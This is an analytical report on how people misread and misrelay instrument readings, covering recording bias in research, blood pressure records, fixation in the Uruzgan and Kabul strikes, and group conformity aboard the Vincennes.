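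Kennedy and Uphoff tested the clerical explanation in 1939. They had believers and disbelievers in telepathy write down guesses from a telepathy test, then compared the sheets with the actual guesses. The observers recorded 126 of the 11,125 guesses wrongly (1.13%). Believers made 71.5% more errors that raised the telepathy score than disbelievers did, while disbelievers made twice as many errors that lowered it.

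Those percentages rest on small counts, because dividing 126 mistakes between two groups and two directions leaves only a few dozen for each comparison. Kennedy also had a stake in finding biased recording, which he needed to explain away Rhine's results. However, Harris and Rosenthal (2024) mention a 1952 study by Sheffield and Kaufman that also found biased recording errors in parapsychology. They do so in *Parapsychology*, a report they had written decades earlier for the US National Research Council.

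Rosenthal reviewed such counts in 1978. According to Harris and Rosenthal's summary, his review covered 21 studies and about 139,000 recorded observations. About 1% of the observations were wrong, and twice as many errors favoured the hypothesis as went against it.

So in 10,000 observations one would expect about 100 errors, 67 that favor the hypothesis and 33 that count against it. These largely cancel out, leaving a net bias of about 34 observations, or a third of one per cent. Rosenthal was known for studying how experimenters bias their results, yet he and Harris concluded that recording errors could probably have only a small effect on the average result in telepathy research. That is much less reassuring for a doctor acting on one reading over the phone than for a scientist averaging thousands, because errors in other readings can't offset an error in that one.

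*Artifacts in Behavioral Research*, apparently describing the same count, says that the experiments "happened to be at hand" and were not a random sample. The review's 1% is therefore not a base rate for hospitals, ships or anywhere else.

Rosenthal's wider work on experimenter bias has also drawn some criticism. In his most famous animal study, students timed rats in a maze after being told the animals were "maze bright" or "maze dull", although there was no real difference between them. *The experimenter as a source of bias*, a textbook chapter, notes that the study had few students and its results are not statistically robust by present standards. It also notes that Barber and Silver strongly criticized his methods as early as 1968. They mainly disputed the claim that expectations change how subjects behave, so their criticism does not necessarily undermine the count of recording errors,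 but evidence from other researchers would help.

A published statistical result usually contains enough numbers for a reader to recalculate it and check whether they agree. *The (Mis)reporting of Statistical Results in Psychology Journals* (Bakker and Wicherts, 2011) reports that about 18% of results were incorrectly reported. In around 15% of articles, recalculation changed at least one result from significant to not significant, or the reverse. The errors often agreed with what the researchers who made them had expected. This is fairly close to misreporting a display, because researchers generally read such numbers off a computer screen before putting them in a paper.

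Bakker and Wicherts asked researchers who had published articles with errors for their raw data, to find out where the errors had come from, but only 24% sent it. For the rest, the article alone doesn't show whether an error was a typing slip, a wishful reading or a deliberate change to improve the result. Journals have long preferred significant results, so incentive and expectation also usually bias reporting in the same direction.

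Selective checking may account for a good part of this bias. Suppose a researcher makes 100 random errors, 50 that help her hypothesis and 50 that hurt it. She is pleased with the helpful ones and leaves them alone. The others look wrong to her, so she goes back to the screen and catches half of them. That leaves 50 helpful errors and 25 unhelpful ones, the same two-to-one ratio that Rosenthal found, even though her expectation affected only which readings she checked and not how she read them. If many biased records arise this way, telling people to be more objective will achieve little, and checking welcome readings as often as unwelcome ones will achieve more.

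Expectation can affect how people read some displays much more than others. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour research, argues that bias is more likely when a variable is poorly defined, when the thing observed is hard to perceive, and when the observer has to make a subjective assessment or has an interest in the outcome.

In the early twentieth century, the French physicist René Blondlot announced the discovery of "N rays", which supposedly made reflected light slightly brighter, and many scientists said they had seen them. *Artifacts in Behavioral Research* repeats Richard Feynman's account of how the episode ended. Blondlot darkened a lecture room to demonstrate that an aluminium prism bent the rays, and his assistant called out the brightness at each angle. When the lights came up, the American physicist R. W. Wood was sitting in the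 front row with the prism in his hand. The assistant had been reporting readings while the prism was missing from the apparatus.

A heart rate in large digits, by contrast, is well defined, easy to see and readable without judgement. The nurse may have an interest in it, but that is only one of the four conditions. So N rays and playing cards are not good evidence about how often people misread a plain number, though they are better evidence about faint radar returns and smudged scans.

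Scientists' standard defence is "blind" recording, in which the person taking the data doesn't know which subjects received which treatment, and so doesn't know what result to expect. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* argues for this practice. It is hard to use on a hospital ward, because a nurse has to know his patients, and much of his value comes from having expectations about them.

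### Blood pressures that stop just short of the limit

Blood pressure measurement is a good place to look for these effects outside the laboratory. With the traditional method, a doctor or nurse inflates a cuff, lets the pressure fall, and notes the level on a moving column or dial when certain sounds begin and stop. The reading lasts only a moment and depends on the observer's hearing. Some people also tend to round a scale up and others down, according to Catalog of Bias' *Observer bias*.

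The simplest pattern is that people write down too many readings ending in zero. Traditional blood pressure gauges have a mark every 2 millimetres of mercury, so about one reading in five should end in zero. Wen and colleagues (1993) found that nearly four in five routine readings from pregnant women did. Haste is enough to explain this. Nobody hopes for a final zero, and someone who writes 90 for 88 in one patient may well write 90 for 92 in the next. But the habit still causes harm when a treatment limit is a round number, because many borderline patients are recorded as exactly at the limit, and whether they get treated then depends on whether the rule is "90 or above" or "above 90".

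A cluster of readings just below a limit is more suspicious. From 2004 the British health service paid family doctors partly according to how many of their patients with high blood pressure had a reading of 150/90 or lower. Carey and colleagues (2009) examined records from the years around that change and found a growing excess of upper readings just under 150. Rounding would produce an excess at 150 itself, and doctors presumably hoped that their treatments were working before 2004 too, so the timing suggests that the payments were responsible.

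Even so, the doctors may not have written down anything false. A doctor who gets 154 may properly wait five minutes and try again, since blood pressure often falls as a patient relaxes. If the second reading is 148, she records it and stops. She would not have repeated a first reading of 148. Every number in her records is one the gauge showed, but the records as a whole are too low. She has not misreported any display, as this report uses the term, but anyone who uses her records to judge how well the practice controls blood pressure will get the wrong answer.

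### The smooth anaesthetic

During surgery, an anaesthetist traditionally charts the patient's blood pressure and pulse by hand every few minutes, copying them from a monitor. Once monitors could store their own readings, researchers could lay the two records side by side. Cook, McDonald and Nunziata did this in *Differences Between Handwritten and Automatic Blood Pressure Records* (1989), and Reich and colleagues did it again in 2000. In both comparisons the handwritten charts were smoother, with lower peaks and shallower dips than the automatic record. (How often hand copying goes wrong in general is a matter for the later section on procedures.)

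Expectation could produce this. An anaesthetist who thinks a patient is stable may see a sudden blood pressure reading of 190 as a blip and write 160. But an incentive would have the same effect, because the chart is a legal document and steady readings are easier to defend. Haste would too, because pressures swing most when something is going wrong, and the anaesthetist is then too busy to write and has to fill in the chart afterwards from memory.

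Some of the smoothing may be good judgement. A surgeon who leans on the cuff can produce an absurd reading, and extreme values are more likely than ordinary ones to be artefacts. Part of the gap may also come from how often readings are recorded. If the machine stores a reading every minute and the anaesthetist charts one every five minutes, the machine's record will usually contain the higher peak even when every handwritten number is correct. A fair comparison would match each charted value with what the monitor showed at that moment.

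Two charts aren't enough to show which explanation is right, but more detailed comparisons could narrow it down. If haste is the cause, the smoothing should be worst in the busiest minutes. If anaesthetists are protecting themselves, they should tone down alarming readings more than equally unusual harmless ones. If they are filtering out artefacts, the missing peaks should mostly be single readings with normal values on either side. When an anaesthetist decides that a reading of 190 was false and writes 160, a later reader sees only the 160. Writing "190, surgeon leaning on cuff" would preserve both the reading and the anaesthetist's opinion of it.

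### Counting the same expectation twice

Mixing the two does harm even when the relay reasons perfectly, as a little arithmetic shows.

Suppose a radar operator thinks, before looking at his screen, that an approaching aircraft is four times as likely to be a threat as not. His prior odds are 4 to 1. He then gets an unclear glance at the display. What he sees would be twice as likely if the aircraft were harmless, so the glance favours "no threat" by 2 to 1. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

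4/1 × 1/2 = 2/1

The operator now thinks a threat is twice as likely as not. He has updated correctly, and his best one-word guess is "threat".

His commander started with the same 4 to 1, for the same reasons. She hears "threat" from a man who has just looked at a screen and naturally takes it as news from the screen. If she treats it as fresh evidence worth 2 to 1, she calculates:

4/1 × 2/1 = 8/1

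The display pointed away from a threat, but she has become more certain of one because she counted the prior twice. The operator's odds of 2 to 1 already combined their shared prior of 4 to 1 with the contrary evidence from his glance at the display. By multiplying his odds by 4 again, she gets 8 to 1, which is four times too high.

She could be more careful and ask what he would have said if his glance had favored the other answer. If his glances never give evidence stronger than 2 to 1 in either direction, he would have said "threat" whatever he saw, because no single glance could outweigh odds of 4 to 1. She then learns nothing about the display from his report, so she should keep her starting odds. That is better than moving to 8 to 1, but the evidence from his glance is still lost.

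| What the commander hears and how she treats it | Her odds of a threat | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "The glance favoured no threat, 2 to 1" | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| "Threat", which she knows he would have said anyway | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| "Threat", taken as fresh evidence worth 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

In the last row, she puts the chance that the aircraft is harmless at one in nine, but given everything the two of them know, it is one in three.

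The numbers here are invented, and real operators don't speak in odds. But the same mistake can happen simply because a listener can't tell how much of a report came from the screen and how much from beliefs she already held, even without stress, wishful thinking or misreading. *Artifacts in Behavioral Research* makes the related point that biased observation by scientists is more serious than biased interpretation, because observation often happens in private, while colleagues can dispute an interpretation once they have the data.

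A relay should therefore pass on the reading first and then, separately, his judgement of it, because he may know things that the listener doesn't. If he has watched the same aircraft turn towards the ship twice, his suspicion is based on evidence, and he should say what it is. The nurse on the phone can say first that the monitor shows 118 and "possible atrial fibrillation", and then that he suspects a loose electrode because Mrs Hale is sitting up and chatting. The doctor may disagree with him about the electrode, but she will know what the monitor showed.

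## How one explanation survives contrary readings

Suppose that at two in the morning the nurse has good reason to blame a loose electrode, because Mrs Hale is sitting up and chatting. At 2.20 he replaces the electrode, but the monitor still shows 118. At 2.40 her blood pressure has fallen, and by three o'clock she is too drowsy to chat. If he still tells the doctor that the equipment is faulty, he may have read every number correctly but failed to change his mind as the readings came in.

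This is scenario fixation, which develops over a series of readings. Expectancy bias affects how someone interprets a single reading, as with the playing cards. A fixated nurse can still report accurately if he gives the doctor every reading as well as his explanation. His reports go wrong once he starts using that explanation to decide which readings to pass on.

### Why people stick with a first explanation

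De Keyser and Woods (1990), who studied people running complex systems, called this a fixation error. In their account, a fixated person keeps to one assessment or plan over time despite available clues that could have prompted a revision. This is different from the problem of a nurse who never saw the blood pressure reading. The first explanation is usually reasonable, given what the person knew when they formed it.

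They described three patterns. In "everything but that", people try one explanation after another but never the right one. Something close to this happened during a heart operation that Cook and colleagues described in 1992. A drug pump signalled that no drug was flowing while the drug was pouring into the patient. The doctors switched the pump off, which cut the power but not the flow, and then looked elsewhere for the cause of the patient's falling blood pressure until the drug bag was almost empty. (They treated the low pressure correctly, and the patient came to no harm.) In "this and nothing else", people repeat the same action or recheck the same instrument without making progress. In "everything is O.K.", they explain away one sign of trouble after another.

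Sticking with an explanation is often right, because many alarms are false and a doctor who rethought the diagnosis at every odd reading would never settle on a treatment. Doing so is most dangerous in what Johnson and colleagues (1988) call garden-path problems, where early clues strongly suggest a plausible wrong answer and later clues suggest the right one more weakly.

Stress may make people more likely to miss later clues. Easterbrook argued in 1959, from a review of experiments, that strong emotion narrows the range of cues people use. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988) found that when time is short, simple decision rules can produce more correct choices than thorough methods. So a hurried person who accepts the first explanation that fits may be using the best method available, even if that explanation turns out to be wrong.

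Those claims about stress and time pressure come from experiments, but most of the evidence on fixation itself does not. Gaba and DeAnda (1989) staged simulator emergencies for trainee anaesthetists, so they knew which fault they had introduced and when each clue appeared. Woods and colleagues (1987), writing about nuclear power, found that it usually took someone with a fresh view to break a team's fixation. Accounts of the most famous examples, the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, come from investigators who already knew the outcome. The three patterns are useful for sorting such cases, but they don't show how often a sensible first guess turns into a fixation.

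### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, an American drone crew watched three vehicles in southern Afghanistan for about three and a half hours, far longer than the seven minutes the crew of the Vincennes had, and still misjudged who was in them.

American Special Forces and Afghan troops had landed before dawn at the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. When the crew of a gunship spotted vehicles a few miles to the north, it was natural to suspect reinforcements. But *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) points out that nothing in the intercepts referred to those vehicles. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, including shopkeepers, students and families, who were travelling together for protection from the Taliban. At 0846 two American helicopters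 destroyed the vehicles, killing as many as 23 people and injuring 12.

The drone, an MQ-1 Predator, sent its video to a crew in Nevada and to a team of analysts in Florida, called screeners. The screeners typed what they saw into a chat room. In Nevada, a mission intelligence coordinator read their messages aloud to the pilot and the sensor operator, who aimed the camera. The pilot then radioed an air controller in Khod, who told the ground force commander beside him. The screeners had no direct line to either man in Khod.

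*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) publishes the official record of the radio traffic and cockpit conversations, which the Los Angeles Times obtained through a freedom of information request. The record is unusually complete for the crew in Nevada because it includes what they said among themselves. For Khod it has only the radio calls, so readers can't use it to check exactly what the controller told the commander.

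The drone filmed from about 14,000 feet, in infrared until sunrise. Its video showed where the vehicles were going, when people got out and roughly how big they were. It could not show what anyone intended or had under their clothes, and it was a poor guide to age and sex. The screeners reported no women, although there were women on board. They also agreed with the crew that some passengers had rifles, but none did. The screeners were often wrong themselves, so other people's distortion of their findings does not explain every error, but they were right that there were children.

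### From "children" to "adolescents"

The table lists the reports of children in order. Its times and wording come from Holder and from Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay based on the transcript and the investigation file.

| Time | What the screeners reported | How the crew took it | What the pilot radioed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0536–0537 | At least one child near an SUV, then a child helping to load it | The sensor operator swore, asked for a still image and allowed "maybe a teenager" | Nothing yet |
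| 0538 | Two children at the SUV | The coordinator said he hadn't seen two children | "Two possible children", along with a "possible rifle" |
| 0540–0541 | A man helping a child into the back of the SUV | They saw a scuffle and someone being thrown into a truck | "Potential use of human shields" |
| 0738–0740 | A count of the passengers; agreed to "adolescents", then cut the number to one | The sensor operator guessed an age of about twelve | "Two possible children", then "potential adolescents", then only one |

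When the pilot said "possible" at 0538, he misreported how certain the screeners were. Their messages, as an intelligence sergeant later read them to investigators, had no such qualifier. The pilot told the investigators that he added "possible" when the screeners called something and the crew were not sure. The habit is defensible, and he described the rifle the same way. But he merged what was on two displays, the video and the chat messages. If he had said "the screeners see two children, and we can't see them", the controller would have known that the two groups disagreed.

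The call about human shields is harder to classify. The crew may have reinterpreted what they saw when the man helped a child into the SUV, or they may have been watching something else in the back of the pick-up. Either way, the pilot radioed it without asking the screeners.

At 0738 the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The crew settled on early teens, and the screeners accepted "adolescents", so the screeners share some responsibility for the change. The controller said he would tell the commander, but added that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Both men in Khod had worked with very young Afghan fighters, and the controller thought a "military-age male" could be as young as 13. By that definition, a boy could be counted as a man. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the American investigation, recommended banning the term "military-age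 male" because it had come to imply hostility.

The helicopter crews could not see the drone's video. According to Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), they heard about three weapons and 21 military-age males, and nothing about adolescents or children. This evidence is weak because it comes from a blog post quoting someone else's account. The crews had also set off believing the vehicles had heavy weapons. Nobody had seen any on them, but a report at 0330, before anyone had detected the vehicles, had mentioned heavy weapons among Taliban to the south. If the belief came from that report, it was an error of source. The helicopters stopped firing when their crews saw brightly coloured clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*.

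### The vehicles turn away

The reports about direction are stronger evidence of fixation. Shortly before 0700, after two fighter jets flew over, the vehicles stopped heading south towards Khod and turned west. At 0708 the controller said the vehicles might be trying to flank his position or avoid contact. The pilot reasonably answered that he couldn't tell yet.

From 0710, the lead screener messaged the crew that the vehicles seemed to be "evading the area" and then that they were too far from friendly forces to be flanking. The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell, and then that the jets had spooked them. At 0719 he suggested to the crew that the vehicles might have called off an attack, but he didn't mention that the screeners thought they were leaving. The pilot asked whether they were turning south, the coordinator agreed, and the pilot radioed that the road was trending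 south. Geographical Imaginations recounts that nobody passed the screener's assessment to the controller.

The pilot later called flanking the "most conservative" assumption, because it protected the soldiers on the ground. An Air Force inquiry took his side, arguing that his job was to pass on positions and the commander's job was to interpret them. This is a good rule for someone relaying information, but the pilot had not followed it consistently, since he had interpreted a scuffle as a sign of human shields.

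The screener apparently still believed the vehicles carried enemies after she revised her view of where they were going. Her correction used the word "evading", which implies an enemy, and she also told investigators that stopping to pray, as the passengers had done at dawn, was very suspicious.

A more senior officer missed the turn altogether. Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the Special Forces task force from Bagram, watched the video and told investigators that the vehicles were moving towards Khod. One of them pointed out an icon in the corner of the picture that showed the direction of travel. "Okay," Benton said, "well I missed that." He had also not looked at a map. According to one investigator, the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod at the start and 15 when the helicopters struck. (Other estimates of the final distance run from 11 to 21 kilometres.)

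The people who questioned the explanation arrived late, as the research on nuclear plants would suggest. At a headquarters in Kandahar, an officer starting the day shift noticed that the vehicles were moving away and fetched a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan saw no hostile act or intent in the video. He thought that anyone screeners could identify as a child in such a poor picture must be quite young. The headquarters decided to have other helicopters stop the vehicles and search them. The commander in Khod didn't know about this plan, and he cleared his own helicopters to attack. However, Cowan also said under questioning that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times".

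McHale blamed both the drone crew and the command posts. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), he found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. He also found that the command posts had failed to give the commander evidence that the vehicles were *not* a hostile threat. (The Los Angeles Times seems to have lost the "not". In its account, the drone crew had failed to provide evidence that the vehicles *were* a threat, which reverses the criticism and aims it at different people.)

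Holder argues instead that the crew were collecting what the rules required for a lawful strike, not trying to find out who was in the vehicles. The controller had called them "bad" before the drone arrived, and said his side would have to work on getting "enough to engage". He brought in the drone to look for weapons. From then on, in Holder's view, the crew treated children as an obstacle to a strike.

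This fits the controller's question about teenagers and toddlers very well, because he accepted that there were children and asked only whether they might count as fighters. It fits the sensor operator's first reaction less well, because he seems not to have believed there was a child there. The crew also wanted to fire, and the sensor operator called the convoy "a sweet fucking target". Their expectations and wishes favored the same conclusion, so we can't tell from the transcript how much each contributed.

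### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Eleven years later, an American strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children. Three days before the strike, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and American forces had intelligence warnings of more attacks. They followed a car for eight hours and concluded that it was an imminent threat to the airport, but neither the car nor the man using it posed any risk.

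The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, a public fact sheet, summarises an inquiry that interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. It attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias means favouring evidence that fits an existing belief, so the phrase could cover a misread image, a failure to revise a judgement over eight hours, or both. The inquiry found no violation of law and concluded that the people involved had sincerely believed there was a threat.

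The resemblance to Uruzgan may be misleading. The full report is classified, and the fact sheet contains no transcript or timeline. It doesn't mention anyone seeing a contrary reading, or show whether a relay reworded or dropped one. The assessment of who was in the target area was wrong, but the fact sheet doesn't show whether somebody noticed a child and failed to get the message through, or whether nobody noticed. A message that failed to get through would be a communication failure like those in Uruzgan, but if nobody noticed a child, there may have been no misreport.

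### Is "fixation" only hindsight?

The Kabul fact sheet ends by noting that what is clear now was less clear in real time. The same caution applies to Uruzgan, because it is easy to call people fixated once everyone knows who was in the vehicles. If the passengers had been Taliban, the same crew might have been praised for not letting a few blurry shapes distract them. *So What Went Wrong?*, a chapter of a guide to understanding human error, lists cognitive fixation among the typical mechanisms but warns against "folk modeling", which roughly means giving a failure an impressive name and treating the name as an explanation.

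A fair test has to use only what people could have known at the time. One such test is whether they let any reading count against their explanation. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that a truck is carrying fighters, and a 50% chance that his next good look will show a rifle. If seeing a rifle would raise his estimate to 90%, then not seeing one has to lower it to 70%, because the two possibilities must average out to where he started:

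0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%

Even if he thinks fighters hide their rifles, so that he has only a 10% chance of seeing one, seeing none should still lower his estimate slightly, to about 79%.

At about 0530 the sensor operator remarked on cold spots on the passengers' chests, and the pilot said that people had been wrapping their weapons in their clothes so that drone crews couldn't identify them. He had some reason to think so: the sensor operator mentioned a recent strike in which a crew had watched men for hours without seeing a rifle, and photographs taken afterwards had apparently shown weapons. This would justify treating the absence of visible rifles as weak evidence that the passengers were unarmed, but not ignoring it, let alone treating it as a sign of guilt. Anyone listening at 0530 could have pointed that out without knowing who the passengers were.

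Another test is whether someone watching the same display reached a different view before the outcome was known. The screener's messages about direction meet this test, because she typed them an hour and a half before the strike. She turned out to be right, but that doesn't make her a better judge of the video in general, given the rifles she and her colleagues thought they saw. Still, the crew had her assessment in front of them, and a map could have settled the question of distance, yet they didn't pass her assessment on. "Fixation" therefore seems a fair description of the crew on the question of direction, but it is less certain on the question of the children, because Holder's explanation covers much of the same evidence.

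Fixation fits the commander least well. At 0744 he and his controller heard intercepted calls for fighters to gather. His men reported women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an impending attack, and he could hear heavy machine guns at a checkpoint to the south. Under De Keyser and Woods's definition, a person is fixated only if they had the clues that should have changed their mind, and much of the information that might have changed the commander's mind never reached him. If the pilot had read out the screener's two messages and the commander had ordered the attack anyway, the case for calling him fixated would be much stronger.

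## How crews and teams confirm a wrong report

The commander in Uruzgan got his information through one chain of people, so nobody further along could restore what the pilot left out. The captain of the Vincennes could rely on a roomful of people, several of whom had the airliner's altitude on their own consoles and could have corrected the coordinator when he called out a descent. According to Admiral Crowe, three of them supported his report instead.

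Agreement normally deserves some trust. If two nurses look at a patient's monitor separately and both report 118, it very probably shows 118. But a second person's report sounds the same whether or not they checked the display. People can agree on a wrong report because they doubt what they saw, because they sensibly defer to whoever spoke earlier, or because they hear one person's report repeated by several others.

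### Doubting what one saw

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch put students, one at a time, in groups whose other members were secretly working for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. Asch reported in 1955 that 123 students gave the wrong answer on 36.8% of those rounds, though about a quarter never went along with the group. Students judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

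Asch interviewed the students afterwards. Very few of those who had gone along with the group seemed to have seen the lines differently. Most had decided that their own eyes must be at fault, and some knew the group was wrong but didn't want to stand out. Students in both of these groups saw the lines correctly and misreported them anyway.

The size of the group mattered less than whether it was unanimous. Participants made errors on 3.6% of rounds when one person opposed them, 13.6% when two did and 31.8% when three did. Adding more people made little further difference. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of their usual level.

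Attempts to repeat Asch's experiment have given mixed results. Perrin and Spencer (1980) tested British science and engineering students and got one conforming answer in 396 trials. Bond and Smith (1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. But Franzen and Mader (2023) tested students in Bern and got an error rate of 33%, close to Asch's. Paying people for correct answers reduced it only to 25%. The effect is evidently real, but its size depends on the people tested.

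A console operator is in some ways easier to sway than Asch's students were. An altitude reading changes every few seconds, unlike the lines the students compared, so an operator who remembers 11,000 feet and hears "descending" can easily suppose the number has changed since he looked. But he can look again, and his colleagues are not usually trying to mislead him.

### Following whoever spoke first

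People can also agree on something false even when none of them is afraid to disagree. Economists call this an *information cascade*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out the theory in 1992.

Suppose a line of radar operators each get one private glance at an aircraft, and each glance is right two times in three. They speak in turn, saying only "climbing" or "descending". The first operator says what he saw. The second does the same, since even if her glance contradicts his, the evidence is evenly balanced and she may as well trust her own. Now suppose both have said "descending" and the third operator saw a climb. If he began with no opinion, his odds of a descent are:

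2/1 × 2/1 × 1/2 = 2/1

The third operator should say "descending", even though his own glance suggested otherwise. He would have said the same if he had seen a descent, so the fourth operator learns nothing from his answer. She and everyone after her are in the same position he was.

The first two operators will both be wrong one time in nine and both be right four times in nine. Otherwise they disagree, and the process in effect starts again with the next pair. A long line of operators therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If a hundred of them had written down what they saw and voted, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

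Anderson and Holt (1997) tested this with paid students who drew coloured balls from hidden urns and announced their guesses in turn. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some of them were wrong. However, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 such experiments and found that when following the others would have been the better choice, people usually stuck with their own information. This is hard to reconcile with Asch's results unless a face-to-face majority exerts social pressure beyond the information its answers provide.

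Cascades depend on people sharing their conclusions without the evidence, which is another reason to report a reading separately from one's judgement of it.

### One source that comes back as several

In *circular reporting*, a single report arrives by more than one route and so looks like several. The nurse mistakenly tells the doctor 108, the doctor writes it in the chart, and the nurse later reads the chart and feels surer that it was 108. He feels surer because he doesn't realise the entry came from his own report, not because he is deferring to the doctor.

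Before the 2003 war, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball made up a claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The American commission that examined the intelligence failure in 2005 found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had distributed almost 100 reports from him, and that he was the source of virtually all the information intelligence agencies had on the subject.

Something similar seems to have happened on the radio during the Vincennes engagement. According to the timeline in the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, the coordinator told the carrier Forrestal at 0651 that the aircraft was an F-14, and the carrier answered that it held the track. The carrier was very probably looking at the Vincennes's data, so its answer was not the independent confirmation it sounded like. The Forrestal was far off in the Gulf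 of Oman, and its radar plane never picked up the airliner by radar or transponder, but the plane had joined the data link on which the Vincennes was sharing its tracks. Even if the carrier had its own radar contact, "holding" a track means only knowing where an aircraft is, which is no evidence that it is an F-14.

### Who else on the Vincennes saw a descent?

Crowe wrote of the coordinator's three supporters that "it is not clear that they had arrived at that conclusion independently". He didn't name the three, but the testimony supports his doubt. One tracking operator said he had noticed the altitude falling and announced it on a voice circuit. He said he knew the coordinator and the identification supervisor had noticed it too because they had also said so aloud. A missile supervisor remembered a falling altitude at 20 miles. Others, including the captain's air adviser and the man whose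 console showed no altitude, reported only what they had heard.

The ship's rules reserved the main internal circuit for seven posts, but on the day the identification supervisor, the radar controller and several others were also on it, and still more stations had "punched" in. Because so many people shared the circuit, fewer of them could form an opinion before hearing someone else's.

Officers deferred to the coordinator even though he was a petty officer. In Fogarty's opinion, the coordinator saw the officer in charge of the air-tracking team as inexperienced and weak, and stepped in to lead it himself. Fogarty adds that everyone accepted the coordinator's reports. Captain Rogers had made a reasonable decision to move his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, but this left a less experienced man in charge of the tracking team. In the last minute that man repeatedly pressed the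 wrong buttons while the system prompted him to select a weapon. General Crist thought the change had "in effect denied a double check" on what the operators were reporting. The adviser beside the captain might have provided one, but he was also handling radio reports about both the gunboats and the aircraft. He later said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

One officer objected at about 0651. He jumped up and told the captain and the adviser "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to show that he had heard. Asch's results suggest that a single dissenter can make others more willing to say what they see, but only if they hear him. This officer seems to have spoken to the captain and the adviser, not to the operators. Crowe noted that nobody else challenged the F-14 label.

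The crew of the frigate Sides had more doubt. Two of its operators decided that the aircraft was an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims and said they had told their tactical action officer, who didn't remember hearing it. Another man recalled growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. At 0653, about a minute before the Vincennes fired, the frigate's captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was no threat.

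The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that Carlson took the aircraft for an airliner but didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that the cruiser's Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his. This may well be true, but the evidence is thin. The history doesn't quote Carlson, and Fogarty's timeline records his judgement of the aircraft without explaining his silence. The timeline also gives different grounds for that judgement. Carlson considered how close the aircraft would pass to his own ship, how little an F-14 could do to a ship, the lack of radar emissions, and precedent. Since he was weighing what an F-14 could do, he may not have ruled one out. He may have had no firm identification to pass on, only a view that the Sides was safe.

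If the history is right, Carlson was in the position of the third radar operator, giving up a correct reading because he thought someone else had better evidence. The Vincennes did have better evidence, and its radar agreed with his. But he had heard the crew's conclusion over the radio, not their radar data, and he could not tell from his own ship that the two disagreed. The Vincennes had also taken tactical control of the Sides only minutes earlier, which can't have made it easier to contradict.

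### How many witnesses are four?

The coordinator and his three supporters make four witnesses. A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of what four people are worth when they tend to make the same mistakes:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of witnesses and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one person's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. With four witnesses and a correlation of 0.8:

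4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 4 / 3.4 ≈ 1.2

So four such people together are slightly more reliable than one. The formula is based on how far the average of several estimates is likely to be from the truth. If each estimate has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it scatters), the average of n of them has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent witnesses whose average would be equally reliable.

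| Witnesses | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 1.25 | 1 |

As the bottom row shows, the effective number of independent observers can never exceed 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler made this point about expert opinion in 1985. At a correlation of 0.8, the entire crew of a cruiser would count as fewer than 1.25 independent observers, so making witnesses more independent helps far more than adding witnesses.

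The formula assumes that everyone gives a number, that all are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that their errors average out to zero in the long run. The Vincennes case violates most of these assumptions. "Descending" is not a number, and a man without an altitude read-out is less accurate than a man with one. If fear of an attack pushed every estimate downwards, the formula would overstate the value of combining them, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured ρ for that crew.

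The same point holds for a yes-or-no report. Suppose that hearing "descending" from one operator who has checked his screen multiplies the odds of a real descent by 4. Four operators who checked separately would multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. If one checked and three repeated him, the right multiplier is still 4. A captain who can't tell these cases apart could overrate his evidence by a factor of 64.

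### Speaking up and checking twice

Airlines began training crews to challenge one another in the early 1980s, after several crashes in which a junior pilot had noticed a problem and hinted at it too gently. This became known as crew resource management. Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of the training. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and behaved more as their instructors wanted, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had made flying safer. An effect on safety may be impossible to show, because crashes are so rare and so much else about aviation improved over the same years.

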